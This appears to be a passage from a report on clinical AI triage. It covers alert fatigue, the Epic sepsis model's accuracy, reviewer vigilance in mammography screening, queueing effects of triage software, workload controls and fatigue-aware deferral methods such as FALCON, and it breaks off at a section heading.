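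About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers had found ways a determined user might exploit the software. The state nevertheless extended the approach with three more pilots, announced on 5 October and described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One, from August AI, compares each renewal request with prescription records and screens the patient for suicidal thoughts. At first, a prescriber will review each renewal before the patient receives it, but in later phases only afterwards.

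## How frequent alerts and long sessions affect reviewers

In Utah's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew a prescription. A physician who approves one correct renewal after another may start to check them less carefully, and people tend to call this fatigue. That word covers at least four effects, which have different causes:

| Effect | Cause | How to measure it | Remedy that follows |
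|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to false alerts | Most earlier alerts were false | Compare responses to true alerts before and after a run of false ones | Fewer, more accurate alerts |
| Vigilance decrement | Time on the task since the last break | Track the share of serious cases found by position in the session | Breaks or shorter sessions |
| Misses of rare targets | Very few cases are serious | Show the same serious cases in sets where they are common and rare | A mix with more serious cases |
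| Tiredness from total workload | Hours worked and cases read | Compare error rates by hour of the shift and by daily volume | Shorter shifts or fewer cases |

A remedy for one effect may not help with another. Rest, for example, can reduce fatigue from a long session, but a nurse who has learned that an alert is usually false has just as much reason to ignore it when rested.

### The Epic sepsis model

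The best-known case of frequent alerts with a low yield is a sepsis model that the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to a press summary from the NHLBI, a US government research institute, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It therefore flagged about 6,900 stays to find 843 cases, about one in eight.

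Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis and calls Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise. Low positive predictive values are common in this field, though. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a range of 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments.

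In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set each threshold so that the model flagged in advance 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original version.

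The second version is clearly better, but it can still produce a great many alerts. It calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can exceed the threshold many times:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score used as the threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true alert, counting sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
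| Alerts per true alert, counting sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the second version. Sepsis developed in 14.5% of flagged patients, but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

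These studies count alerts and check whether they were correct, but they don't measure how clinicians responded, so they can't show how much habituation the model caused. With 24 false alerts for every true one, staff would probably learn to pay less attention, but that is an inference.

### Why an override is not always an error

Hospitals often judge alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. This rate can be high even when clinicians judge every alert correctly, because they would still dismiss the false ones. The share they would dismiss is 1 − PPV, where PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of alerts that are correct. For the second Epic model, that would be 74% to 87% of flagged patients.

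Suppose a hospital gets 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct. If its clinicians dismiss exactly the 80 false ones, they make no mistakes. If they dismiss 80 at random, they miss about 16 of the 20 patients who need help. The override rate is 80% in both cases, so the hospital has to follow up the patients whose alerts were dismissed to find out whether clinicians are dismissing the right ones.

The rate at which reviewers dismiss alerts means little by itself, as the breast-screening studies described earlier show. In PRAIM, radiologists kept their original decision after 52% of the safety-net alerts. In GEMINI, the extra reviewers decided against recall in 96% of the cases that the software had raised. A far smaller share of the GEMINI cases led to a cancer diagnosis, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that those reviewers were less attentive. Rates for sepsis alerts can be much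 lower. Clinicians using COMPOSER answered "no infection suspected" to between 18% and 30% of its alerts.

An override can also be right when the alert is correct but comes too late to help. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could flag patients doctors were already treating for infection.

Accepting an alert can also be an error, and it is often easier than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after software has marked it as highly suspicious. Agreeing with the software may lead to a needless biopsy, but disagreeing means extra documentation, reassuring the patient, and possible liability if the software is right. A low override rate may therefore mean clinicians are deferring to the software against their own judgement.

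### Does accuracy fall during a reading session?

The idea of a vigilance decrement comes from research on wartime radar. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. Later rules for medical work drew on findings like these. NHS guidance on cervical screening, for instance, called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

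Some evidence seems to show a large decline in radiologists' performance over long sessions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) reports that "recall" in reading mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. It attributes this finding to a 1997 conference paper by Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale on how the time of day affects the reading of film mammograms.

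The meaning of the percentages is unclear. In machine learning, recall means sensitivity, so the fall would mean more missed cancers. In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of all screened women called back for further tests, so a fall may mean fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also call the figure the "correct recall rate", which suggests sensitivity, but they don't define it. They then use the same curve to set a third measure, how often simulated experts correctly classify slides of bowel tissue. Unless the 1997 paper confirms that the figure measures sensitivity, it does not establish a rise in missed cancers.

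A large English trial tested the vigilance decrement more directly, in routine screening. If attention fades during a batch of mammograms, two readers who work through it in the same order will both be least attentive for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader should mean that at least one of them is fairly fresh for every woman. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned batches to the same order or opposite orders at 46 screening centres:

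| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. At most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it. The short batches are a more serious limitation. The median batch had 35 women, and reading 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so many batches may have ended before readers' attention could fade.

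The same team therefore used data from the trial to study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 readers through as many as 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected. They also describe an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women that found a small fall of about 5% over the first 100 mammograms.

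The English result is compatible with both no decline and the decline found in Norway. In the English data, each additional five mammograms multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% CI 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 mammograms, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4%, with a confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The effect in both studies is much smaller than a drop from 78% to 66%, if those figures do measure sensitivity.

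### Fewer false alarms as the session goes on

Readers' behaviour changed during a session in a way that could be mistaken for fatigue. In the English data, the share of women a reader wanted to recall fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th mammogram, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Cancer detection hardly changed, so most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms. False alarms also fell in Norway, by 19% over the first 100 mammograms.

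Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue (d′) from their reluctance to call something cancer (c):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here, z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a reader starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and ends with 85% and 97.1%. The reader's d′ is 2.93 both times, but c rises from 0.18 to 0.43. This reader has become more reluctant to recall women but can distinguish cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. If sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity stayed at 95%, d′ would fall to 2.68, indicating that the reader had become less able to distinguish the two.

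Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found a pattern like the first one, in which c shifted without a corresponding change in d′. They suggest that a similar shift could explain the Norwegian result, since the number of cancers a reader misses by becoming more cautious about recalls depends on how cautious the reader already was. The English readers' recall rate rose again after a break, so compulsory breaks could add false alarms without finding more cancers.

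The recall rate also fell when readers went through the same batches in reverse, so the order of the women does not explain the fall. But the readers chose when to stop, and a tired reader could take a break before making more mistakes. The study is good evidence for letting screening readers set their own pace, but much weaker evidence about clinicians who can't leave a queue or must respond whenever an alert appears.

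### Missing what is rare

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a theory of how reviewers behave when the target is rare. Because they expect almost every case to be harmless, they may stop searching too soon or want stronger evidence before flagging a case, even though their ability to distinguish targets from harmless cases (d′) stays the same. This can affect the first case of the day as much as the last, so a break would not help.

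Their screening data can't show how large the effect is, because cancer was rare throughout (screening found it in 0.82% of women). Measuring the effect would require showing readers the same cancers in sets with different proportions of cancer.

In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer at a lower rate among the scans classed as normal when they used the AI viewer. This is a hint from clinical practice that rarity may reduce detection, but even if the normal tag caused the difference, the radiologists may have been trusting the software rather than responding to rarity.

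### Long shifts and heavy workloads

The evidence that clinicians do worse late in a long shift is more consistent. The 2019 review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Their first reports on 8,062 images differed from the final ones in ways that could affect the patient in 1% of cases earlier in the shift and 2% in the last two hours. Another study in the review, of 2.9 million examinations, linked major discrepancies to longer shifts, higher volumes and the later part of the shift.

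*MURA* (2017), which introduces a collection of bone and joint X-rays, cites a 2010 study by Krupinski and colleagues. Radiologists in that study detected significantly fewer fractures at the end of the working day than at the beginning.

These findings don't completely separate tiredness from other causes. Cases late in a shift may be more urgent or complicated, and a busy department has more interruptions and less time per image. A discrepancy between two reports also doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Still, a doubling in the last two hours of a shift is large enough to matter in a service that relies on human review.

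The screening trial shows no such pattern between a reader's first batch of the day and later ones. Pairs of readers found cancer in about 0.85% of women, whether the batch was the first of the day for both readers or a later one for both. But readers typically read only two batches a day, so a later batch did not necessarily follow a heavy workload.

Tests outside routine practice can give quite different results from clinical data. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop where 197 radiologists' specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In the English screening service, however, specificity rose during a session. The clinical data are a better guide to a screening service because radiologists in a workshop know their decisions won't affect a patient, and they may be reading a set with far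 more cancers than usual.

### How routing changes the work

When software removes easy cases, the remaining ones are harder on average. At the reading speeds measured in PRAIM, a reviewer reading continuously for an hour would get through about 71 scans from the original mix, but only 54 if the tagged scans, which are quicker to read, were removed.

Based on the PRAIM figures, removing the tagged scans would also raise the number of cancers found in the remaining list from 6.7 to roughly 16 per 1,000 scans. That should reduce reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets. Total workload would fall too, provided the hospital doesn't fill the time saved with more scans.

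Routing probably makes every hour more demanding, because it removes easy scans that may give readers a short rest between difficult ones. This is an inference, since PRAIM did not measure tiredness. The English screening results don't test it either, because those readers worked through the full mix of easy and hard scans. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that gives some reason for concern. The performance of its 22 baggage screeners declined little over time when images came at a low or medium rate, but did decline at a high rate.

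Models that account for reviewers' tiredness when assigning cases may still leave out how difficult each case is. Zhang and colleagues count every case sent to a person as one unit of workload, though they acknowledge that real cases differ. A router built this way would treat 50 hard scans as no more tiring than 50 easy ones.

Clinicians who review cases that software has already decided face a different problem, because errors can be rare. In Qiu and colleagues' study of 551 acute cases, the half that the system would have accepted contained only three errors in 276 diagnoses. A clinician checking all of them would see an average of 91 correct diagnoses for each wrong one. This resembles Mackworth's clock test, in which people watched a long series of ordinary events for an occasional exception.

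Checking AI diagnoses only partly resembles a vigilance task, because a diagnosis stays on the screen and the clinician can take as long as necessary. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that these features may protect mammogram readers from a vigilance decrement. The rarity of errors and the clinician's trust in the AI are probably greater dangers. Each correct diagnosis gives the clinician another reason to expect the next one to be correct, just as each false sepsis alert gives a nurse a reason to dismiss the next.

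Toro-Tobon argues that clinicians can't reliably care for patients and also catch the errors of complex AI systems. The argument is based on how people work under pressure, not on a measured failure rate, but a simple calculation supports the concern. At two minutes per case, checking the 276 diagnoses would take more than nine hours, and even a clinician who stayed fully attentive would find only three errors.

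## Managing the order and size of the review queue

If reviewers miss more when they have more to read, sending them extra cases can leave more patients in danger. Take 10,000 cases, 100 of them serious, and two possible thresholds for review. All the figures are invented, to show when more review becomes less safe:

| | Narrow threshold | Wide threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 1,000 | 3,000 |
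| Serious cases among them | 90 | 97 |
| Reviewers' sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Serious cases found | 81 | about 78 |
| Serious cases never escalated | 10 | 3 |
| Serious cases escalated but missed | 9 | about 19 |

The wide threshold sends reviewers seven more serious cases, of which they find between five and six. But because their sensitivity is lower, they also miss nine cases they would have found under the narrow threshold, so the department finds about three fewer serious cases overall.

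To do as well as the narrow threshold, the reviewers would have to find 81 of the 97 serious cases, which is a sensitivity of about 83.5%. In general, if the narrow threshold escalates n₁ serious cases to reviewers with sensitivity s₁, and the wide one escalates n₂ at sensitivity s₂, widening helps only when

s₂ / s₁ > n₁ / n₂.

Here the right-hand side is 90/97, or 0.928, so the wide threshold's gain disappears if reviewers lose about 7% of their sensitivity. The better the narrow threshold already is, the smaller the loss needed to cancel the gain. If it escalated 96 serious cases and the wide one 99, a loss of just over 3% would be enough.

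A fall of ten percentage points is much larger than anything in the English screening data, so the example shows a possible effect rather than a typical one. A hospital would also struggle to detect a fall in sensitivity from its own data. It would need about 420 escalated serious cases at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 83.5%. If there are 90 such cases per 10,000 patients, reaching 420 at the lighter workload alone would require about 47,000 patients.

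Extra cases also make patients wait, and the wait grows much faster than the number of cases. If cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order, the average wait is

uT / (1 − u),

where T is the average time per case and u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Suppose each review takes five minutes and 1,000 cases keep the reviewer busy 30% of the time. The average wait is about two minutes. With 3,000 cases over the same period, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 45 minutes.

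### What reordering does to each patient

The usual way to protect urgent patients from a long queue is to review flagged cases first. This doesn't give reviewers more time to read, so any reduction in one patient's wait adds to the waits of others.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, calculated how much waiting time these algorithms save. The FDA team collected the published accuracy of 82 triage devices that the agency had cleared, which averaged 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. They then modelled a clinic in which 10% of patients have the urgent disease and each image takes ten minutes to read.

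With those figures, the software flags 19.4% of images, about half of them wrongly. Let v be the share of the radiologist's time that flagged images take up. If the radiologist finishes each image before starting another, the standard formulas for a queue with two priority classes give an average wait of uT / (1 − v) for flagged images and uT / [(1 − v)(1 − u)] for the others. For a single radiologist, this works out as follows:

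| Radiologist busy | Wait without software | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 9 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 12 minutes | 233 minutes |

The software makes little difference in the quiet clinic, because there is seldom a queue to reorder. In the busiest clinic, it saves a correctly flagged patient about three hours. But it misses the disease in one urgent patient in 20, and these patients wait 43 minutes longer than they would without it, because they are behind all the flagged patients, half of whom don't have the disease. An average over all urgent patients hides this longer wait.

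Thompson and colleagues likewise find that the time saved per diseased patient rises steeply with workload, from about two minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time to "about an hour" at 80%. The hour seems too high for their stated inputs. With one radiologist and ten-minute readings, the average wait at 80% is only 40 minutes without the software, so the software can't save an hour. Even if the radiologist interrupts other readings for each flagged image, the formulas give a saving of about 36 minutes. The saving does rise with workload, but a hospital should calculate the amount from its own reading times.

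They also find that the software helps less with two radiologists on duty, which suggests comparing its cost and benefits with those of hiring another radiologist. In the clinic where one radiologist is busy 80% of the time, adding a second would cut the average wait from 40 minutes to about two, for both flagged and unflagged patients. The software is cheaper, but it can't shorten the wait for patients it fails to flag.

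### Too many flags, and several diseases in one queue

Prioritising every case is the same as prioritising none, so false positives eventually eliminate the benefit of triage. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* shows where this loss begins in a simulated brain-imaging service with one radiologist. The device checks for a blocked major artery on CT angiograms, which make up 30% of the scans. The rest are plain CT scans, which no device checks for bleeding under the skull's lining (subdural haemorrhage).

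As the device was made more sensitive, it also raised more false alarms. With the radiologist busy 80% of the time, the time saved for patients with a blocked artery peaked when the device wrongly flagged about 20% of the angiograms without a blockage. At that point, patients with a subdural haemorrhage waited up to about 15 minutes longer than they would have without the device. As the false alarm rate rose further, the time saved shrank and the extra wait for patients with a haemorrhage grew to about 50 minutes.

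The paper reports that, as the clinic got busier, the average time saved for a blocked artery always exceeded the average delay for a haemorrhage. But its simulated service has almost four patients with a haemorrhage for every one with a blocked artery. If a minute matters equally to both, a 15-minute delay for each haemorrhage cancels a saving of nearly an hour for each blocked artery. A 50-minute delay would cancel a saving of more than three hours, longer than the average two-hour wait without the device. A minute may well matter more for a blocked artery, but someone has to make that judgement before choosing the device's threshold.

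A service with several devices can put all flagged scans in one priority class or rank them by disease. Ranking generally saves more time for the disease at the top but causes longer delays for urgent diseases lower down. The department must also decide whether a new flag should interrupt a reading in progress. In the simulation, interrupting raised the largest time saving for blocked arteries by about 25 minutes, but this advantage disappeared when the clinic was very congested. The simulated radiologist resumes the earlier scan exactly where they left it. In practice, radiologists may have to reread part of it, so the real advantage of interrupting is probably smaller.

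Both analyses also assume that radiologists read equally well however long the queue is. They can therefore predict when a radiologist will open a scan, but not whether the radiologist will recognise the disease.

### A hospital's worklist before and after

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested a reordered worklist with eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a gap of four weeks, they reported the same X-rays again, this time in an order set by software that labelled each one critical, urgent, non-urgent or normal. A collapsed lung or free air in the abdomen counted as critical. Turnaround is the time from the start of a reporting session to the finished report:

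| Software's label | X-rays | Median turnaround, order of arrival | Median turnaround, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 684 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Normal | 415 | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

Reordering alone can't explain the results in this table. It should have made the normal X-rays wait longer, yet their turnaround time also fell by 90%. One reason is that the radiologists got a second tool at the same time that drafted reports from the software's findings. The median time to report an X-ray fell from two minutes to about half a minute, and to 12 seconds for normal ones.

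Faster reporting explains only part of the fall. Each radiologist's share was about 132 X-rays, or around four and a half hours of reading at two minutes each, but the median wait in the first session was over 11 hours. In the first session, X-rays joined a live worklist as the hospital took them, while the second session used a saved set. The wait measured in the first session therefore probably included time when radiologists were doing other work or waiting for new X-rays. Sridharan and colleagues warn against interpreting their turnaround times as an individual patient's waiting time.

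The second session also had an advantage because every radiologist had already reported the same X-rays and had had a month to get used to the new system. Four weeks may be long enough to forget a particular image, but the study had no group that did the sessions in the opposite order.

The gap between labels within each session is better evidence about the ordering. Turnaround did not differ significantly between the labels without AI, but with AI, median turnaround was about 45 minutes shorter for critical X-rays than for normal ones. This shows that the radiologists followed the new order, although only 28 X-rays were labelled critical. How long missed emergencies waited is unclear because the software assigned the labels, so a collapsed lung it overlooked would count among the normal X-rays.

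The study also did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the shorter queue is a benefit. Twelve seconds may be enough for a normal X-ray with a finished draft, or some radiologists may have been accepting the draft with little more than a glance. Results in other settings have been less impressive. Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomised trial of AI-assisted chest X-ray reading in emergency patients that found no significant difference in efficiency, and a study of prostate scans in which AI made the work take longer.

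### Controlling how much reaches the reviewer

Reordering leaves the size of the queue unchanged. Seven other controls limit the load on each reviewer or add capacity, and each can fail in its own way:

| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert budget | Fixes the number of alerts per day or shift | Leaves out sick patients on a bad day |
| Severity tiers | Interrupts staff only for the most dangerous cases | Nobody opens the lower tiers |
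| Merging duplicates | Combines repeated alerts about one patient | Hides a later deterioration |
| Second model | Screens flags before a person sees them | Dismisses a dangerous case |
| Workload cap | Limits the cases one person may review | Leaves the excess in a backlog |
| Breaks | Interrupt long sessions | Change how readily reviewers flag cases |
| Backup reviewers | Add capacity when the queue grows | May know the patients or the work less well |

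Under an alert budget, a patient above the risk threshold may get no alert if enough other patients are at higher risk. Suppose a ward allows 40 alerts a day and usually has 30 patients above the threshold. If an outbreak raises that number to 80, the budget would suppress alerts for half of them, although each would have received one a week earlier. It is safer to bring in more staff when alerts exceed the budget, and to exempt red flags from the budget altogether. PRAIM's safety net suggests that rare alerts can be very productive, but the study did not vary the number of alerts, so it can't be used to determine the right budget.

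Severity tiers work as a priority queue for reviewers' attention. An alert in the top tier might trigger a phone call to a doctor, as critical laboratory values do, while one in the next tier goes to a list that someone checks every hour. The queueing models support keeping the top tier small, although they predict waiting times rather than patients' outcomes. Each lower tier also needs a named person responsible for it and a deadline, or its alerts will in effect be discarded.

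Merging duplicates matters most for software that recalculates a score every few minutes, as Epic's sepsis model does. The estimated fall in deaths after COMPOSER's launch provides some evidence on outcomes, but nobody separated the effect of its silent periods from that of the alert itself. A sensible rule would end a silent period early if the patient's risk rises sharply or a new danger sign appears.

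A second model, of the kind *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* recommends, can shorten the queue without raising the first model's threshold. If a second model kept 95% of the serious cases among the 3,000 flagged under the wide threshold and dismissed 70% of the harmless ones, reviewers would receive about 963 cases, 92 of them serious. If their sensitivity then returned to 90%, they would find 83 serious cases, compared with 81 under the narrow threshold and 78 under the wide one.

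The second model must keep at least 93% of the serious cases just to match the narrow threshold, and it may miss the same subtle cases as the first model. Adding a language model to COMPOSER showed that this kind of filter can make alerts more accurate, but not yet that patients get treatment sooner.

Cervical screening has long had workload caps. Under US federal rules, laboratory staff may examine no more than 100 slides by eye in 24 hours and must spread that number over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes a slide. Within that maximum, the laboratory must set a personal limit for each screener based on their performance.

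Radiology studies that link long shifts and high volumes to more discrepancies indirectly support workload caps. Zhang and colleagues also cite a radiologist who made a critical error after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50, though one case can't establish that the volume caused the error. The association found in the studies also doesn't show where to set a cap, and a fixed cap may become too high once software removes the easy cases.

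A cap on daily reviews doesn't reduce the number of cases that arrive. If 1,200 cases arrive each day and reviewers may read only 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a day until someone adds reviewers or raises the threshold for review. Any cap therefore requires backup reviewers, who need to start before the queue is long because waits rise steeply once reviewers are busy most of the time.

The English screening data include direct evidence on how breaks affect the number of cancers found, and give little support for compulsory breaks where readers already set their own pace.

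### FALCON: counting the work already done

The controls described so far apply the same rule to a reviewer's first case and their hundredth. Zhang and colleagues propose FALCON (Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation). Like other learned deferral methods, it chooses between the model's answer and a person's, but it also accounts for how many cases the person has already handled.

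It starts from a curve for the person's accuracy w after n cases in a session of length L. During a short warm-up, while n is at most aL, accuracy rises:

w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / aL)²

After that it falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − bL)])

Here w₀, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy. The parameters a and b set when accuracy peaks and when it falls fastest, and k sets how sharply it falls. With one of the published sets of values and a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after five images, and is about 96% after 20, 83% after 40 and 70% after 80.

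Suppose the model has a 75% chance of being right about an image. Handing the image to the person raises the chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points if they have already reviewed 20 images and by 8 if they have reviewed 40, but lowers it by 5 if they have reviewed 80. Each handover also makes the person less accurate on later images, so giving them an easy image early makes them more likely to get a difficult one wrong later. A rule that considers each image separately doesn't account for this effect.

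FALCON therefore includes workload in the system's state, which at each step consists of the current image and n. If the person takes the image, n rises by one, and otherwise it stays the same. This is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action affects the next state and the whole sequence has to respect set limits. Here the limits are a minimum and a maximum share of images that go to the person. To get an auto-accept fraction of about 40%, the researchers required the person to handle between 55% and 65% of the images.

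The program learns its policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions, each with a new fatigue curve. It earns one point for every correct decision, whether the person or the model made it. The training method, PPO-Lagrangian, combines two techniques. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves the policy in small steps, by giving no extra credit for changing the probability of an action by more than 20% in one update. The Lagrangian part adds a penalty for breaking each limit and adjusts it as training goes on:

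new penalty = max(0, old penalty + α × violation),

where α is the size of the adjustment. For the upper limit, the violation is the share sent to the person minus the limit, so the penalty grows while the policy sends too much and shrinks when it sends less. The lower limit works the other way round and stops the policy from bypassing the person.

These limits hold on average across sessions. A single session with many difficult images could exceed the upper limit, so a hospital that wanted a strict cap would have to add a counter. It would also have to reserve part of the allowance for red flags, which should reach a person regardless of the policy's output.

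### What FALCON gained in simulation

The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier deferral methods, using accuracy averaged over every possible share of cases accepted automatically. On images of human colon tissue, FALCON scored 84.1, against 83.2 for the best of the others. On microscope images labelled by the direction of their collagen fibres, it scored 86.1, against 84.6. On two sets of everyday photographs, it led by 1.1 and 3.0 points.

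FALCON's lead grew with the severity of the fatigue. In a test on one of the photograph sets, where every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, it led by 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. This fits its designers' explanation of why the method works, but it also means that the benefit depends on how much real reviewers tire.

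In the colon-tissue test, fatigue lowers the simulated people's accuracy from a peak between 90% and 100% towards a floor of 60% to 70% within a session of 100 images. English mammogram readers showed no such decline, so FALCON's advantage in a service like theirs would probably be closer to 0.8 points than to 5.0.

No person reviewed cases in these tests. Even the tests in the section called "Real-world Human Studies" are simulations that use the 1997 mammography figures. The simulation also makes a reviewer's errors depend only on workload, so a tired simulated reviewer is as likely to misread an obvious image as a subtle one. Real reviewers handle some kinds of cases better than others, and learned deferral gets much of its value from those differences.

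The simulated person's accuracy doesn't recover during a session either, even while the model handles a run of images. It returns to normal only when the next session starts. Zhang and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of handovers, but a policy trained this way can't learn that ten minutes' rest might be better than giving the next difficult case to the model. If real reviewers do recover, the policy may also leave them idle when they could safely take more cases.

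The points system is another obstacle to clinical use, because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. Training could instead weight each error by the seriousness of its consequences, but the published results would then be little guide to how well the policy performs.

### Learning from the reviewer's recent record

A reviewer's accuracy can change for reasons other than fatigue. A trainee may improve during a session, and a doctor may recover after lunch. Computer scientists call such changes expert drift. Mou and colleagues developed EDA-L2D, a method for handling expert drift that doesn't assume accuracy follows a particular curve. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session. The other uses a network with a memory, which receives each image along with a record of whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right.

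They tested both on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell during each working day and partly recovered after midday breaks. This pattern came from a study of trainee radiologists. The combined system's average AUROC was 0.792 with a method that ignored time, 0.837 with separate rules and 0.836 with the memory. When the simulation used the pattern of trainees in an emergency department instead, the figures were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806. They exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect smaller gains.

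A smaller test replayed real answers from people who had labelled everyday pictures, though none were clinicians. It used 200 answers from each of three people, chosen because their accuracy drifted. The version with a memory beat the method that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the first two differences were statistically significant. This evidence is slightly better than FALCON's, because the real answers reflect which pictures people found hard. But the answers already existed, so the test can't show how people behave when software changes what they receive.

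The memory of the person's recent results contributed little. Withholding all information about whether the person had been right lowered accuracy in the simulated picture test by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain came from learning when in the session the person tends to do badly. If that holds in hospitals, a department could get much of the benefit by scheduling fewer difficult cases late in a shift. Recent results were more useful when the person departed from their usual pattern, but the largest reported drop from withholding them was still only about 0.6 points.

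Feedback would also be harder to get in medicine. The picture tests gave it immediately or after every ten images, but a biopsy result may take days and an interval cancer may take two years to appear. That is too late to tell whether a radiologist is tired on a given afternoon. A second radiologist could check answers sooner, but this would use the reviewing capacity that the system is meant to save.

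EDA-L2D learns about a person only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a radiologist it has classed as tired, it gets no data that would show the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending a few cases anyway to check. They also warn that an employer could use the record of someone's errors to monitor them, and that human oversight shrinks whenever the model takes over. Their proposed extension would track several people and send each case to whoever is currently most reliable. A hospital needs the option of another reviewer, because a difficult case at the end of a shift may be unsafe to leave with either the tired reviewer or the model.

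## What the reviewer needs to see

Even a fresh reviewer with a short queue can make the wrong decision if the message with a case leaves out information they need. Research on explainable AI is mostly about why a model made its prediction. An explanation might show, for example, that a sepsis score of 0.82 came mainly from the patient's breathing rate and age. But the reviewer has to decide what to do about the patient, so they need to know why the system sent the case, which evidence supports or contradicts the concern, what is missing, how soon to act and which actions they can take.

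Software may escalate a case for reasons unrelated to its prediction. For example, it might escalate a child's X-ray because its developers tested it only on adults. A heatmap of the areas that influenced its prediction would then explain an output nobody should use. The radiologist would learn more from one line stating that the software has no valid result for children.

### One patient, two messages

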